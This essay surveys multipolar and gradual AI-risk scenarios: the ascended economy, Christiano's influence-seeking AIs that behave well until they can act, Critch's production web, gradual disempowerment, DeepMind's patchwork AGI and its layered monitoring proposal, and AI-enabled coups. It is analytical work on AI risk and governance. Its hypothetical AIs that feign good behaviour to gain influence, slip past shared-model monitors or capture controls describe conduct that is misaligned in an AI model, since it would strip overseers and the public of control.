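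In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander applied the idea to AI. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, and each replacement is profitable. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without serving anyone.

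Alexander saw that this needs explaining, because somebody has to buy the products. A steel company that accepts payment in mining robots and a robot company that accepts payment in steel could supply each other forever. But the first companies must sell to people, and the first investors are people too, so he thought such a loop would probably form only by accident. Small distortions might add up to such a loop. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each layer passes on 99 percent of what the customer wanted, only 37 percent of it reaches the mine.

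He didn't expect this future himself. He thought a superintelligent AI would emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

### From easy measurements to the production web

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that a single AI would suddenly overpower everyone. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described two other kinds of failure.

One risk comes from pursuing what is easy to measure. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to make Bob vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether he should. AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so companies get better at raising profits and police forces at reducing *reported* crime. For a while people notice the problems and correct the measures, as a health ministry can when hospitals game a target. Eventually the system becomes so complicated that people need AI to design the corrections,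 and that AI also pursues something measurable. This can happen without anyone wanting it, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The other failure does involve AIs with aims of their own. Training tries a huge number of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. An AI that wants influence will score well, because behaving well is a good way to get influence. Many such AIs might make themselves useful for years, until a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover. Christiano thought the danger was the same whether the reasoning took place in one computer or across "a whole economy of interacting agents".

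He presented both as problems people would face if they failed at "intent alignment", which means building AIs that try to do what their users want. Andrew Critch, a former MIRI research fellow, thought intent alignment might not be enough. In March 2021 he published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes scenarios in which humanity dies out although no single human or machine is the cause.

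A process is agent-agnostic if it would go much the same way whichever agents took part. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea, explained in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles matter more here than individuals. To understand such a failure in a market, one would ask whether the market has monopolies, regulators and unions, and worry less about what any particular firm might do.

Critch's main example is the "production web":

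1. Companies buy AI management assistants and let them run more and more of the business.
2. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another.
3. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing come to supply everything the others need.
4. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
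5. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The pressure to produce does the optimizing. Closing one company would change little, because a competitor would take over its business.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended this argument from the economy to states and culture. It starts from the observation that all three serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run them. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but even a dictator who ignores public opinion needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. If AI can do their work, he has much less reason to keep them healthy, educated or content.

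In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and labour's share has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. AI could reduce both. A company that insists on close human oversight will decide more slowly than its rivals, so it must hand decisions to AI or lose business. Workers lose their wages, and with them their influence as customers. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers more dependent on AI. Rising wages wouldn't be very reassuring, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

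"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two economic outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may live comfortably, perhaps on government payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs.

The closest precedent for states is a country that lives on oil revenue. Its government needs little from its citizens and can often give them little say. Taxes on AI companies might have the same effect, and automated police and soldiers would replace the people who can refuse an order. The precedent isn't conclusive, since Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, though it was a democracy before it found oil and its government still needed Norwegians to do the work.

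Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

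Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy state tries to correct an unhealthy economy, it can just move the problem from the economy to the state. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their standard of living, but they depend on a state that doesn't depend on them. The companies can also spend some of their profits on changing the law.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and "multi-agent" because competition between companies, states, and ideas does most of the optimizing, and nobody has to plan the result.

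The argument is hard to test because no society has functioned without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking warning signs such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. They also propose limits on what AI may own or decide, but expect these to be stopgaps, since a country that gave up the profits would fall behind the others. They write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

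*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario together with one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which small disruptions weaken society until a shock brings it down. It points out that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a weakness because AI development needs enormous investment, and mass unemployment could ruin the customers who ultimately pay for it or provoke governments into stopping it while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, since AI-run companies could buy from one another and any country that stopped would put itself at a disadvantage. But the change might then come with crises that gave people several chances to intervene.

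### A patchwork of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind worry that developers might miss artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task people routinely do, if it first appeared in a group of agents that individually fell short of it. They note that developers mostly test and train one AI system at a time.

For example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends. Together they can produce a report that none could produce alone. Shared protocols already let agents find and use one another's skills. If enough agents with different skills join, the network could become a "patchwork AGI". This might happen slowly, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning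 the work. People might also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the objectives.

Here the optimizer is the network, which may acquire a harmful aim even if none of its members has one. Tomašev and colleagues cite List and Pettit's theory that a group can have its own goals, as the hospital board could. Agents could also do harm without forming a group. For example, pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high together without communicating. But a patchwork AGI that acted as one agent and rapidly improved its own parts would closely resemble the single AI that Yudkowsky feared.

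Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence:

- **Market rules.** Agents trade inside a controlled "sandbox" and pay for the harm they cause. An agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95 percent redundant would pay a high fee, for instance. Agents might also deposit money that they lose if they misbehave.
- **Standards for each agent.** An agent must resist manipulation and allow authorized people to stop it.
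- **Monitoring.** Overseers look for clusters of agents that work together ever more closely and can suddenly solve much harder problems.
- **Law.** Courts, insurers and regulators hold owners responsible and prevent any group of agents from becoming too powerful.

If each of the four layers missed one problem in ten, and the layers failed independently, only one problem in 10,000 would get past all of them. If the layers tended to miss the same problems, as many as one in ten could get through. Such overlap is quite possible where the agents and the AIs monitoring them are copies of one model.

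The sandbox is the weakest part of the plan. Agents are valuable because they affect the real world, and every connection to it is a possible leak. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes the default as an economy that nobody designed and that has no boundary, which is equivalent to AI agents taking part in the human economy. Somebody would therefore have to build the sandbox and make companies use it. Safer agents may also be slower and more expensive, so Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates that let those agents charge more. They acknowledge that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture the central controls.

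A patchwork has since come to look less necessary as a route to AGI. The paper reported that most models could not complete software tasks that took a person three hours. The best models now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents often did worse than one agent. But the case for testing groups holds even if a single general-purpose AI comes before a patchwork, because general-purpose AIs will interact too. Shen and colleagues' finding that a team can act less ethically than the same model working alone also supports testing groups. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) calls this a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. Its proposal for governing agent economies lists detecting an emerging AGI as something still to develop.

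### If every AI did what its owner wanted

The scenarios differ in how much they depend on misaligned AI:

| Scenario | What does the optimizing | Does anyone have to intend harm? | Could it happen if every AI did what its owner wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads that outsource their thinking | Natural selection | No | Yes |
| Ascended economy | Competition for profit | No | Only if small distortions add up |
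| Easy measurements | Trial and error | No | Not in this form |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Training, then the AIs themselves | The AIs put influence before people | No |
| Production web | Pressure to produce | No | Disputed |
| Gradual disempowerment | Competition in several systems | No | Yes, according to its authors |
| Patchwork AGI | A network of agents | No, but the group may come to | Yes, if the group's goals differ from its members' |

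Christiano pressed this question in the discussion under Critch's post, asking why the production web would hurt a company's shareholders if its AI really worked for them. Shareholders need to breathe, so if oxygen ran short, their AI would work as hard to secure it as other AIs worked to secure electricity. Competition may force companies to invest heavily, but it doesn't determine how they eventually use the proceeds, and keeping people alive would cost a vast economy very little. Another commenter added that people could ask aligned AIs to work out how to cooperate. On this view, these stories describe either ordinary misalignment or a failure to reach agreement that capable AIs should be able to avoid.

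Critch accepted that his story was about a failure to reach agreement, but he didn't think alignment would prevent that failure. He imagined a company whose AI at first checks its decisions with the board. The checks take time, so the company falls behind its rivals, and the board tells the AI to stop checking. The AI may warn that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, but it obeys. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the checks, but they have no agreement to do so, and antitrust law may prevent one. Critch also thought alignment was a matter of degree, so tiny errors could add up over a million decisions.

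They were partly talking about different costs, since keeping people alive can cost much less than keeping them in charge. Suppose two automated companies could each earn 30 percent a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 1 percent of its earnings on supporting people. After ten years the first is 2.3 percent larger. If waiting for human approval instead reduces the second company's return to 20 percent, the first is 2.2 times as large after ten years.

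Christiano therefore argues more convincingly that people would survive than that they would keep control. He could reply that people don't need control if their AIs remain loyal without supervision, and this may be true for those who own such AIs. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that each AI can follow its instructions while the system as a whole drifts away from what people want. An AI that replaces all of a company's workers is doing what the company asked, but those workers may own no shares and have no comparably powerful AI to bargain for them. Even owners may not keep their power for long, just as England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its initial wealth.

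Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies that include AI delegates to represent ordinary people, so they accept that aligned AI could help. Another reason for hope, from Bostrom, is that advanced minds might be able to prove to one another that they will keep an agreement. This would remove one of the main obstacles for Critch's boards. It wouldn't help if some owners were better off without an agreement, because their aligned AIs would serve those owners' interests.

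### Seizing power on purpose

Aligned AI would help a general or a company chief who wanted to take over a country. A coup normally needs thousands of people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse, but automated soldiers, hackers and officials might all obey.

A coup using AI differs from gradual disempowerment, although both involve replacing people who could refuse. An army that gradually automates may only be trying to keep up with foreign armies, and no one has to want a dictatorship. In a coup, a few people want one and choose their actions to get it. They are the optimizer, and the AI can be perfectly aligned with them. Christiano's post describes the opposite failure, in which automated forces ignore an order from military leaders.

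The remedies differ too. Requiring several independent people to approve military orders would make a coup harder, but it would do little for workers whose employers no longer need them. A tax on AI profits would help those workers but wouldn't prevent a coup. Some measures could reduce one danger and increase the other. A world authority strong enough to end harmful competition, as Bostrom proposed, would be an attractive target for anyone planning to seize power. On the other hand, if armies had already automated for ordinary reasons, that person would have fewer people to persuade.
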